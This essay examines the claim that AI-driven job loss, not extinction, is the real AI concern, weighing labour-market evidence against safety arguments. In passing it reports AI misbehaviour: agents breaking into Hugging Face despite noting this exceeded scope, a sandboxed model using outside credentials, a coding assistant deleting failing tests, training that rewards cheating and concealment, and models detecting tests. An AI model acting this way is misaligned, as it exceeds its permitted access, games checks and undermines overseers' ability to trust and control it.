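# The argument that technological unemployment, not extinction, is the real AI concern

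## Who says that job loss, not extinction, is the real concern, and what is their argument?

The jobs argument is the claim that the real concern about artificial intelligence is the unemployment it will cause, not human extinction. Technologists and economists have made this argument since at least 2015, mostly in reply to prominent people who had warned that AI might wipe out humanity.

*Technological unemployment* is a lasting loss of work because machines do it more cheaply and the people they replace find no comparable jobs. Economists call the loss of the original jobs *job displacement*. If a bank replaces its tellers with software and the tellers soon find similar work, they have been displaced, but there is no technological unemployment. Evidence of displacement alone therefore doesn't establish a jobs crisis.

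*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its power to shape its future. It includes futures in which people survive but never again decide anything important.

The worry about AI usually involves *misalignment*, which means an AI system pursuing goals that its makers and users did not intend. Misalignment can be minor, as when a coding assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The existential worry is about misalignment in systems too capable for anyone to correct.

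*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. AGI would be enough to threaten most office jobs. Warnings of extinction are usually about superintelligence.

### Ng, Lee and Acemoglu, 2015 to 2021

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught at Stanford and helped create Google's deep learning project, Google Brain, was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu when he made this argument. In Fusion's *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 interview that Splinter also carries, he was responding to people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In the comparison that people remember, he said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying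 of pollution in Martian colonies some centuries from now, but nobody can do anything productive about it today. He was more worried about the job market, because he expected smart machines to displace workers in all kinds of fields, much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

Taken literally, the comparison is about how far off the danger is and whether early work on it is any use, not about whether the danger exists. Ng gave his technical reason for it in an interview with Harris (2015), *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*. Almost all the economic value of AI at the time came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to turn an input into an output, such as a picture into the names of the people in it or an email into a spam label. Ng thought this form of learning was far too narrow to justify talk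 of superintelligence, and that researchers had not yet found the right ideas for the other kinds.

In March 2016 Ng told a conference that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and that governments might have to pay people a basic income, or pay them to study, according to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In 2015 he had said only that job loss was the nearer problem, but in a 2017 talk at Stanford, which Lynch (2017) wrote up for the business school, he also said that hype about evil AI was serving to "whitewash" job displacement, a much more serious issue that Silicon Valley needed to own up to.

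Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, gave the most developed version of this argument in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *New York Times* in June 2017. Lee wrote that the singularity, the supposed moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, was interesting but not pressing, because it might not arrive for hundreds of years, if ever, and no known path led to it from the best existing tools. But he said those tools were about to cause "a wide-scale decimation of jobs". He named bank tellers, telemarketers, paralegals and radiologists, and expected drivers and construction workers to follow once the software could control machines.

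Lee also argued that AI would differ from the Industrial Revolution, which had replaced old jobs with new ones, as when assembly-line workers took over from artisans. AI would mostly just eliminate jobs, and the profits would go to the companies that build and use it. He proposed taxing those companies heavily to fund a basic income for people who retrained or did what he called "service jobs of love", such as taking an elderly person to the doctor. He doubted that this could work outside the United States and China, because most of the taxable profits would end up in those two countries, and he foresaw other nations becoming their economic dependents. He predicted that job loss would cause upheaval on a world scale, and he was much more confident in that prediction than in predictions about superintelligence.

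Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who later won a Nobel prize, made the argument most bluntly in the *Washington Post* in July 2021. In *The AI we should fear is already here*, Acemoglu (2021) wrote that people should fear what AI is now, not what it might become. He cited his own research with three colleagues, in which firms that adopted more AI hired fewer people.

Acemoglu's mechanism differs from Lee's. Many economists expect automation to raise productivity and the gains to create demand for workers elsewhere. Acemoglu granted that this might happen if AI were spectacular, but argued that a mediocre system can be just good enough to replace a worker while producing too little extra wealth to create work for anyone else. On this account, AI's weakness is part of what makes it harmful, so one can consistently believe that AI is unimpressive and that it is putting people out of work. Unlike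 Ng's and Lee's arguments, his works even if AI is not powerful within narrow tasks.

He also listed harms unrelated to employment, including the surveillance of Uyghurs in China, algorithms in American bail decisions, and the damage to public debate on social media. He closed by telling readers to recognise these present harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

### The argument in steps

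None of the three set the argument out formally. Put together, their statements come to something like this:

1. Job loss from AI is real, and it is either happening now or close.
2. Extinction from AI is speculative, or so remote that nobody can usefully work on it yet.
3. Job loss and extinction are separate problems, so that work on one does little about the other.
4. Attention, money and political effort are limited, and extinction takes too much of them.
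5. Therefore job loss should come first.

Critics and defenders call premise 4 the *distraction argument*, and it also appears on its own in many disputes unrelated to employment. Premise 3 mostly goes unstated. Ng, Lee and Acemoglu each treated it as obvious, but the argument depends on it. If mass job loss were one way people might lose control of their future, it would make no sense to treat the two as competing concerns.

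People use the argument to support either a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak one is that job loss deserves more attention than it gets. Ng's 2016 remarks fit this conclusion, since he said he had no objection to other people setting up committees on killer robots as long as he did not have to sit on one. A later Project Syndicate column by Acemoglu, excerpted by MIT News, also fits. It described the risk as "not only (or even mainly)" the rule of superintelligent machines. The *Washington Post* essay ends with the strong conclusion, that extinction deserves no attention at all.

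The premises support the weak conclusion fairly well, if they are true. They do not reach the strong one. A remote chance of a very large loss can still merit some effort, and to rule that out one has to show either that the chance is negligible or that effort now would be wasted. The Mars comparison at least tries to show that it would be wasted. Acemoglu's essay contains a good deal of evidence about present harms, but present harms have no bearing on how likely a future one is, a complaint that the blogger Scott Alexander made at the time in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*

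Premise 2 is also outdated. Ng based it on the narrowness of supervised learning, Lee on AI's inability to plan, create or think across domains, and Acemoglu on AI's poor grasp of language and problem-solving. These descriptions were reasonable at the time but are no longer accurate, as Acemoglu himself now says.

### The revival of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining (the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data). He warned that the AI race could end in human extinction (TechSpot, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him in a post that drew about 37 million views. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic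 did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Critics repeated the old reply within days, though usually with jobs no longer at its centre. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, quoted both men at length in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He accepted that they meant what they said, and he expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. But he doubted the step from a hostile superintelligence to the death of every human being, which he had never seen anyone argue carefully. He also had his own version of premise 4. Ng had argued in 2017 that talk of doom hides other problems, whereas Marcus argues that it makes one of them worse, because every new warning brings the leading companies more investment and so a dangerous concentration of power.

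In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic called the extinction debate beside the point, but he drew only the weak conclusion, granting that people should still look into rogue agents and future superintelligence. His main example was an incident from the spring of 2026, first reported by CNN. An American military analyst had used a chatbot for a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot made up components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air to support a boarding when officials spotted the error. Marcetic also cited the use of AI in choosing bombing targets, and students who let chatbots do their thinking.

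Other writers were less accommodating. The science writer Ball (2026) made the charge in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, described extinction as a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else. The computer scientist Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, restated premise 2 in nearly its 2015 form, arguing that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that the labs' talk of self-improving models is an old trope. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reported that by November the management scholar Ethan Mollick was complaining that doom was "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats.

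Widening the argument from jobs to every present harm makes premise 1 almost impossible to deny, since AI is already doing some damage. But it also makes the argument less focused, because "present harms first" doesn't settle whether unemployment should come ahead of bad targeting software or cheating students. Premise 3 also becomes harder to defend. Marcetic found the ship incident alarming because a war between the United States and China might go nuclear and threaten humanity's survival, which is an existential risk from AI that doesn't involve superintelligence.

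### Where Ng and Acemoglu stand now

Ng no longer accepts premise 1. In May 2026 he wrote in his newsletter, "There will be no AI jobpocalypse." In *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, Ng (2026) called stories of mass unemployment irresponsible and damaging, pointed to strong hiring of software engineers, and predicted a "jobapalooza" instead.

Ng argued that the gloomy story about jobs is popular because some businesses gain from it. Ordinary business software costs perhaps $100 to $1,000 a year for each user. If buyers believe that an AI product can replace an employee who earns $100,000, a price of $10,000 looks cheap. Employers gain too, because blaming AI for layoffs sounds better than admitting that they hired too many people during the pandemic. Ng saw talk of extinction as the most extreme form of the same salesmanship, which makes the technology sound powerful.

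In 2017 Ng thought that frightening talk about AI was covering up job loss, but in 2026 he counts job loss as part of that talk. A seller's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it but does not show that it is false, whether the claim is about unemployment or extinction. Four months before Coxon resigned, Ng also remarked in passing that fears of extinction had lost their force.

Acemoglu still wants the debate to be about displacement and inequality, but he no longer calls the technology feeble. In June 2026 he dismissed about 80% of current talk about AI as "brainless", meaning speculative, in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. He doubts that AGI is close. But in July he said on Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026) that models had advanced faster than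 he expected. In August he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that anyone who still thinks of AI as a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings together plausible words without understanding, has their head in the sand. He also praised its work on mathematical proofs.

He sets out his present view of superintelligence in an essay from September 2026, published in Norwegian the following month as Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor* (2026). The essay was prompted by a series of security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents wrote in their reasoning logs that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope, but that they would continue because the task was otherwise impossible.

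Acemoglu calls the problem "distorted intelligence". Labs use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for scoring well, to raise a few measurable quantities such as user satisfaction or the share of tasks completed. The model learns to score well by whatever means work, including cheating, flattery and concealment. He suspects that because each round of training adjusts the whole model, a new skill in one area can unpredictably worsen behaviour in others. Acemoglu sees the Hugging Face incident as a case of a system with defective controls, while most people see an AI that wants to take control from humans.

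In October, Acemoglu posted a series of questions on AI, the first of which was whether the problem is superintelligence or distorted intelligence. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) replied that this is a false choice. He noted that the traditional fear in AI safety is of systems that are "super AND distorted", and that Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a paperclip-making AI concerned systems that pursue a badly specified target by unauthorised means. They also disagree on the remedy. Acemoglu would confine AI to safe domains, much as laboratories confine pathogens. Gans thinks this would stifle experimentation and leave it in the hands of a few, and would rather deal with failures as they come.

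Gans is right about the concept. Acemoglu describes misalignment as defined above and uses the industry's word for it himself. He and safety researchers disagree mainly about where the technology is heading. Acemoglu expects a "house of cards" that breaks down as people ask more of it, while safety researchers expect the same faults in ever more capable systems. He writes that he sees no convincing sign of models escaping human control if labs train and monitor them better, but that condition matters a great deal. He also now calls the prevention of runaway superintelligence "undoubtedly" important, though he thinks it needs different measures from the broader task of making AI serve society. He is now openly stating premise 3, and he no longer advises people to stop worrying.

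### Four positions

A person can worry about both job loss and extinction, as Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, does. He has predicted that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, a forecast that the philosophers Kumar, Themelis and colleagues discuss. Acemoglu's essay includes him among the industry leaders who see a considerable risk of AI that is both very powerful and seriously misaligned. People who fear extinction but are relaxed about job loss are much harder to name. Hubinger's post covers only extinction, but it is short, so the omission doesn't show that he dismisses job loss.

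| Worried about | Holder and date | View | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs only | Daron Acemoglu, July 2021 | AI already displaces workers; stop worrying about superintelligence | Acemoglu |
| Extinction only | No clear holder | Safety writers usually grant that job loss would be serious | |
| Both | Dario Amodei, 2026 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs may go; powerful AI may be seriously misaligned | Kumar and colleagues; Agenda Magasin |
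| Neither | Andrew Ng, May 2026 | No "jobpocalypse"; extinction is science fiction | Ng |

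## Is job loss the better established danger?

Premises 1 and 2 of the jobs argument amount to a claim that there is better evidence for job loss than for extinction. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that extinction is unlikely. Scott Alexander made this the main point of his 2021 reply to Acemoglu on Astral Codex Ten. He compared Acemoglu's reasoning to arguing that because climate change is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100.

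A more charitable reading of Acemoglu is that people with limited resources should spend them first on harms they can see. That argument requires evidence of current harm, so Alexander followed Acemoglu's links, including one to Acemoglu's own study of hiring. The study found that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI positions, but that there was "no discernible relationship" between exposure to AI and employment or wages across whole occupations and industries. It concluded that AI was not yet having a detectable effect on the overall labour market. Alexander expected AI to cause unemployment fairly soon, but he objected that Acemoglu was dismissing a speculative danger in favour of a current one for which his own paper found little evidence.

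Five years later the evidence is much better, but it still shows a clear effect on some workers and no detectable effect on total employment.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ over 26 million Americans. They followed a fixed set of those firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly take over.

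Across all ages, they found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure is the resulting 19% gap. If both started at 100, they are now at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Most of the adjustment also came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving.

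On the same measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is widening. (Earlier versions of the study led with figures of 13% and 16%, but those came from a different method and shouldn't be compared with the 19%.)

Several details suggest that AI caused at least some of these losses. They fall mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than as an aid. The gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which is hard to explain if the cause is high interest rates or remote work.

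Other details point the other way. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT existed. The gap is larger in the ADP sample, which contains few very small firms, than in national surveys. It also shrinks once the researchers account for the education each occupation requires. That result is ambiguous, though, because educated work may be what AI does best.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). After they improved their data processing, the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. Without accounting for overall hiring, a bad year for firms that employ many exposed workers could look like an effect of AI. The researchers call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

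Unemployment figures for new graduates are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined a national household survey for June, July and August 2026. They chose the summer because graduate unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces for an effect to appear. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. A broader rate that includes people who want a job but fall outside the official count was nearly two percentage points higher than the official rate, but it had not risen significantly either.

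These results are compatible with the payroll study. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop, the survey counts them as employed, even though there is one fewer programmer. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI. Their initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Technological unemployment, as defined above, depends on whether people find *comparable* jobs, so a normal unemployment rate doesn't rule it out. But it also has to last, and these graduates started work too recently to show whether it will.

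### The missing white-collar jobs

Comparing employment with its old trend gives much larger numbers. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too the researchers found that the shortfall came less from layoffs than from reduced hiring.

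This calculation includes no measure of AI. It subtracts the actual number of jobs from a projected one, so the difference includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring boom, and say only that AI may be a cause. The timing also makes AI a slightly awkward explanation, because April 2023 was five months after ChatGPT appeared, which is very early for it to have changed hiring across the economy.

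The size of the gap also depends heavily on which years are treated as normal. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon did a similar calculation using the steady 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019 as the baseline and got a shortfall of roughly 3 million jobs, twice as large.

A less prominent number in the Burning Glass report is better evidence about AI because it compares industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the broader economy, that share hardly changed. This still doesn't isolate AI's effect, because industries that adopt AI early differ from others in many ways, but it is consistent with the payroll study.

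### The economy as a whole

Erik Brynjolfsson told the *Washington Post* in August 2026 that "there is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction," but he called the effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening" (interview excerpted in Slashdot, *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026).

The economics blogger Noah Smith reached a similar conclusion about total employment in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026). He pointed out that the share of prime-age Americans in work is close to its record, even though tariffs and the war with Iran should have pushed it down. Software developers' share of the American labour force is also near its record, although AI has changed their work more than almost anyone's.

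To explain this, Smith used a framework that Acemoglu himself developed with Pascual Restrepo in 2019. In that framework, automation takes tasks away from workers and raises productivity, but it can also create new tasks for people to do. Developers now write less code and spend more time deciding what the AI should write, checking its code and fitting that code into products. Smith thinks that both AI enthusiasts and critics such as Acemoglu too easily assume that the new tasks will be few or harmful.

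The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the mix of occupations. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the jobs most at risk should employ a shrinking share of workers. The lab found that the mix was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Its October 2026 analysis still found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

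Totals like these are good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but they can miss smaller effects. New jobs can offset lost ones, and an occupation can keep roughly its old share of the workforce while firms hire fewer beginners into it. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the labour force, so their employment could fall sharply without changing the national figures much. The totals also don't show that AI is creating jobs, as Smith suggests it might be, because nobody knows what employment would have been without AI.

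### The evidence about extinction

Researchers have no equivalent of payroll data for extinction. The oldest evidence is an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good began in 1965 and Nick Bostrom developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A machine that is better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on, until the machines far exceeded human abilities. Whatever its goal, such a system would have reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both would help it reach that goal. If the goal were even slightly wrong, people might be unable to correct it.

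An argument of this kind can show only what would happen if its premises were true, not how likely they are. People dispute every step, including the last one. Marcus doubts that even a hostile superintelligence would kill everybody.

Tests and incidents bear on one of the premises, that AI systems will be misaligned. Researchers put models in staged situations where breaking an instruction would help them finish a task, and count how often the models break it. There are also real cases, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2015 this sort of misalignment was mostly a theoretical worry, but laboratories now observe it and try to reduce it. However, researchers often design the situations to provoke bad behaviour, and people can still shut down the models involved.

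Experts also give probabilities of extinction, such as Hubinger's personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade. One can check a weather forecaster's 10% predictions against what happened on a few hundred such days, but extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive to check the estimate. Hubinger's number also summarises his view of the arguments and tests just described, so treating it as separate evidence would count them twice. It still has some weight because he works on the problem and sees more of the systems than most people do, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to take jobs like his.

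None of this measures a rate of extinction. To calculate one from the tests, someone would need to know how often much more capable systems would misbehave, how often they would get past the people and software guarding them, and how often the result would be beyond repair. There are no data on any of these, so the rate is unknown, which does not mean it is low.

### El Louadi's case against the extinction argument

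In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis makes a systematic case for premise 2. He divides the risks of AI into observable ones, including job displacement and the concentration of power, and speculative ones, including misaligned superintelligence. He then goes through Good and Bostrom's argument and asks whether anyone has seen each step happen.

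He answered no, writing that no AI system had kept improving itself without human direction and that people had devised every major new design from 2023 to 2025. Performance had improved as companies spent more on computing power, without any sudden acceleration. He regarded the familiar faults of chatbots as ordinary engineering problems, and said their flattery of users looks more like excessive deference than a drive for power.

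Anyone who confidently expected runaway self-improvement by 2025 was wrong, and El Louadi can fairly count that against them. He concedes that the lack of acceleration so far "doesn't rule out future acceleration".

Two of his graphs are much weaker than they look, though. The first has a line labelled as the observed trajectory of AI progress, but he used a known formula to convert growth in computing power into predicted performance instead of plotting test results. Because the formula is smooth, the line could not have shown a sudden acceleration even if there had been one. The second graph compares rising research spending with shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as models approach full marks.

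Some of El Louadi's factual claims look weaker a year later. He called current models "narrow", but in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859 (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. This doesn't refute El Louadi's claim about self-improvement, because people chose the tasks and the model was not redesigning itself. But a model that is better than experts at choosing AI experiments is much closer to what Good had in mind than anything available in 2025.

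One of his claims about misalignment has fared better. He wrote, without giving a source, that the rate of catastrophic failures was falling quickly. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, November 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). That is a large improvement, though not in catastrophic failures as such. But the newer model also suspects more often that it is in a test, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version considered this possibility in 96% of cases (December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

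### How remote is superintelligence?

Premise 2 combines two claims, that extinction from AI is speculative and that it is far off. Lee relied on the second in 2017, when he said superintelligence was perhaps hundreds of years away because AI could not yet plan, create or think across domains. Those reasons no longer hold, since present systems plan and carry out long pieces of work, and a general-purpose model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is plainly doing something creative.

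In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario that El Louadi criticised, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters who wrote it expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

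These dates call for caution because the group's main evidence is its own estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. The group has also just changed its forecast by a lot, which suggests it could do so again. But even if the forecasters are wrong by twenty years, Lee's timescale of centuries would still look far too long. The AI Futures dates are forecasts of capability only, and the arrival of superintelligence would not in itself mean extinction, but the dates do make it hard to argue that the problem is too distant for anyone to work on.

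### Mass unemployment is also a forecast

So far, people have observed a shortfall in hiring, mainly of young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and AI is probably partly responsible. Ng and Lee warned of something much bigger, which has not happened. Forecasts differ enormously on whether it will.

In 2026 Acemoglu predicted that AI would fully automate less than 5% of work within ten years, which would be painful for the people affected but far less than Lee foresaw. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to move to new ones. They think the economy could still create more jobs over the decade than automation replaces, but only about one in seven of the workers who need to move could do so with little or no retraining. Jassem (2026), in *How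 AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, set out more pessimistic scenarios from Anthropic in which losses on that scale could come within four years.

These forecasters disagree about AI's economic effects as well as how capable it will become. Brynjolfsson expects AI to be "enormously more capable" by 2030 and still predicts an unemployment rate within its historical range, because he thinks productivity gains and new work will make up for the jobs that disappear. Earlier waves of automation support his view, since employment and real wages kept rising through them. Anyone who predicts mass unemployment, like anyone who predicts extinction, has to argue that AI will have an effect no earlier technology has had.

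One advantage of the evidence on jobs is that the Stanford team updates its payroll figures every month. If mass unemployment is coming, the gap should spread from younger to older workers and then appear in the national totals while there is still time to respond. Tests of AI models don't provide a similar running measure of how close people are to losing control of them.

But although job loss can be measured, mass unemployment is still a forecast. El Louadi lists displacement as an observable risk and gives its current impact as more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which means jobs that AI might affect, not jobs already lost. By his own standard, the hiring gap is an observable risk, but the 300 million figure should be listed with superintelligence as speculative.

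## How do AI safety writers answer, and does worry about extinction push jobs aside?

AI safety writers usually grant that job loss is a real harm, then explain why they work on something else. AISafety.info, a site where staff and volunteers answer common questions about AI risk, has a short answer headed "Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?" In 2024 it reposted that answer on the forum LessWrong in a collection titled *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, along with similar replies about deepfakes, surveillance and bias.

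### The AISafety.info answer

The writers call technological unemployment "a real concern", though not the kind of life-and-death risk they focus on. They note that weavers, buggy whip makers and bank tellers all lost jobs to machines, but technology also created new jobs, and change was slow enough for workers to learn new skills. They worry that AI will move too fast for such retraining. AGI might quickly replace people in most white-collar jobs while creating few new ones, causing a "brutal transition" and possibly social unrest. In a footnote, they mention the opposing view that language models may be unable to do much of the work in technology jobs even if they can program as well as a person.

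Up to this point, the writers' account is consistent with Kai-Fu Lee's, but they disagree with him about what comes next. They suggest that soon after AGI can do these jobs, humanity might enter a post-scarcity economy, in which nobody needs to work to survive, assuming that AI has not killed everyone. People might still work for fulfilment, or in jobs such as care where others prefer a human. The writers then explain that they concentrate on extinction because they fear that a superintelligence able to outcompete many people in the labour market "might also be able to kill us all".

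This is an incomplete reason for ranking extinction first, because "might" gives no probability. The writers also move from AGI, which takes the jobs, to superintelligence, which causes extinction, but a system can replace a paralegal without being anywhere near able to defeat humanity. In their reply about bias in the same collection, they go a little further and call the dangers of superintelligence "both imminent and of the greatest importance", but they don't argue for either claim there.

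The later version, AISafety.info's *What about technological unemployment from AI?*, no longer says which danger matters more. It gives more space to people who expect many jobs to survive in the short term, either because AI won't be capable enough or because employers and customers value humans for more than their intellect. It is also less optimistic about the transition. The 2024 version said that not needing to work to survive would "probably help the transition". The later one says the transition "might be difficult" and suggests that windfall clauses, promises by AI companies to share enormous profits, might ease it.

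AI safety writers still seem to put extinction first. AISafety.info's *How will future AI affect wealth inequality?* describes inequality as a problem for post-scarcity economies and adds, "let's make sure we don't all die before we get there." The site's *Will superintelligence make a large part of humanity unemployable?* calls employment "likely beside the point" once superintelligence exists, because whether people have jobs, or exist at all, would then depend on the AI's preferences.

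### Who gets the abundance?

The weak step in the 2024 answer is its appeal to abundance. An economy can produce enough for everyone and still leave some people with nothing. People who have only their labour to sell, and can no longer sell it, have no claim on what other people's machines produce unless someone gives them one. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *The Windfall Clause*, the wealth from factories, steam power and railways went at first to only a few countries and individuals, and industrial wealth is still very unevenly spread.

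In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) examined when technology that replaces workers can produce a Pareto improvement, in which some people gain and nobody loses. They found that AI shifts income both by giving innovators a surplus and by changing the prices of labour and other inputs, so wages may fall while the owners of other inputs gain. They also modelled policies to counter these effects. If the total gain is large enough, the winners could compensate all the losers and still come out ahead, but nothing in the market requires them to do so.

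In the comments on the LessWrong post *In defense of technological unemployment*, which sides with the jobs argument, one user pointed out that people whose labour is worthless would presumably still earn something from their capital, such as land. But many people own very little apart from their ability to work.

Under a windfall clause, an AI company commits in advance to donate a significant part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The commitment costs the company little while such profits are hypothetical. But the clause pays out only if there is a windfall, and the mediocre automation that Acemoglu described in 2021 would eliminate jobs without producing one. Competition between AI companies might also pass most of the gains to their customers. If a windfall does arrive, the company has to keep its promise when breaking it would be most profitable.

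Some safety organisations have gone further than AISafety.info. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, also has a project on joblessness. Its *Windfall Trust* sets out a plan for a global social safety net, open to everyone, for people who lose their work to AI.

In *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), Anthropic concedes that retraining and job matching may fail if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. In that case, it thinks governments should consider how fast companies introduce the technology, because the tools for redistribution are imperfect. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises the company's three-stage plan. Capital accounts and wage insurance would start now, and more generous unemployment insurance would follow if unemployment reached recession levels. Payments resembling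 a basic income, funded by new taxes, would come only if unemployment became unprecedented. This answers much more fully the question of who gets the abundance, although Anthropic sells the technology and would like the problem to look manageable.

### What a ranking needs

To rank two dangers, a person needs to know how likely each is, how bad it would be, when it might come, and how much difference extra effort would make. AISafety.info's 2024 answer mainly covers how bad extinction would be.

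Some invented numbers show how much the probability matters. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die) is about 80 million, roughly the toll of the Second World War. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number is about 8,000, far fewer than die on American roads in a year.

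So a sceptic who believes the one-in-a-million figure can put jobs first without making a logical error, but they have to defend the figure. Calling extinction speculative isn't enough, because one in a million is a very confident estimate for a risk whose rate nobody has been able to measure. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", defends the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

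Which problem ranks higher can also depend on how much extra work would achieve. A research programme that cut the 1% chance of extinction by a tenth would save 8 million lives in expectation, but if it made no difference, the money would do more good as wage insurance. Andrew Ng assumed in his Mars comparison that early work would make no difference.

Job loss seems the more immediate concern, since some young workers are already struggling to find work. But Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, argued in *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI* on Cold Takes that it is "too quick" to assume unemployment will be the next big problem, with stranger ones coming much later.

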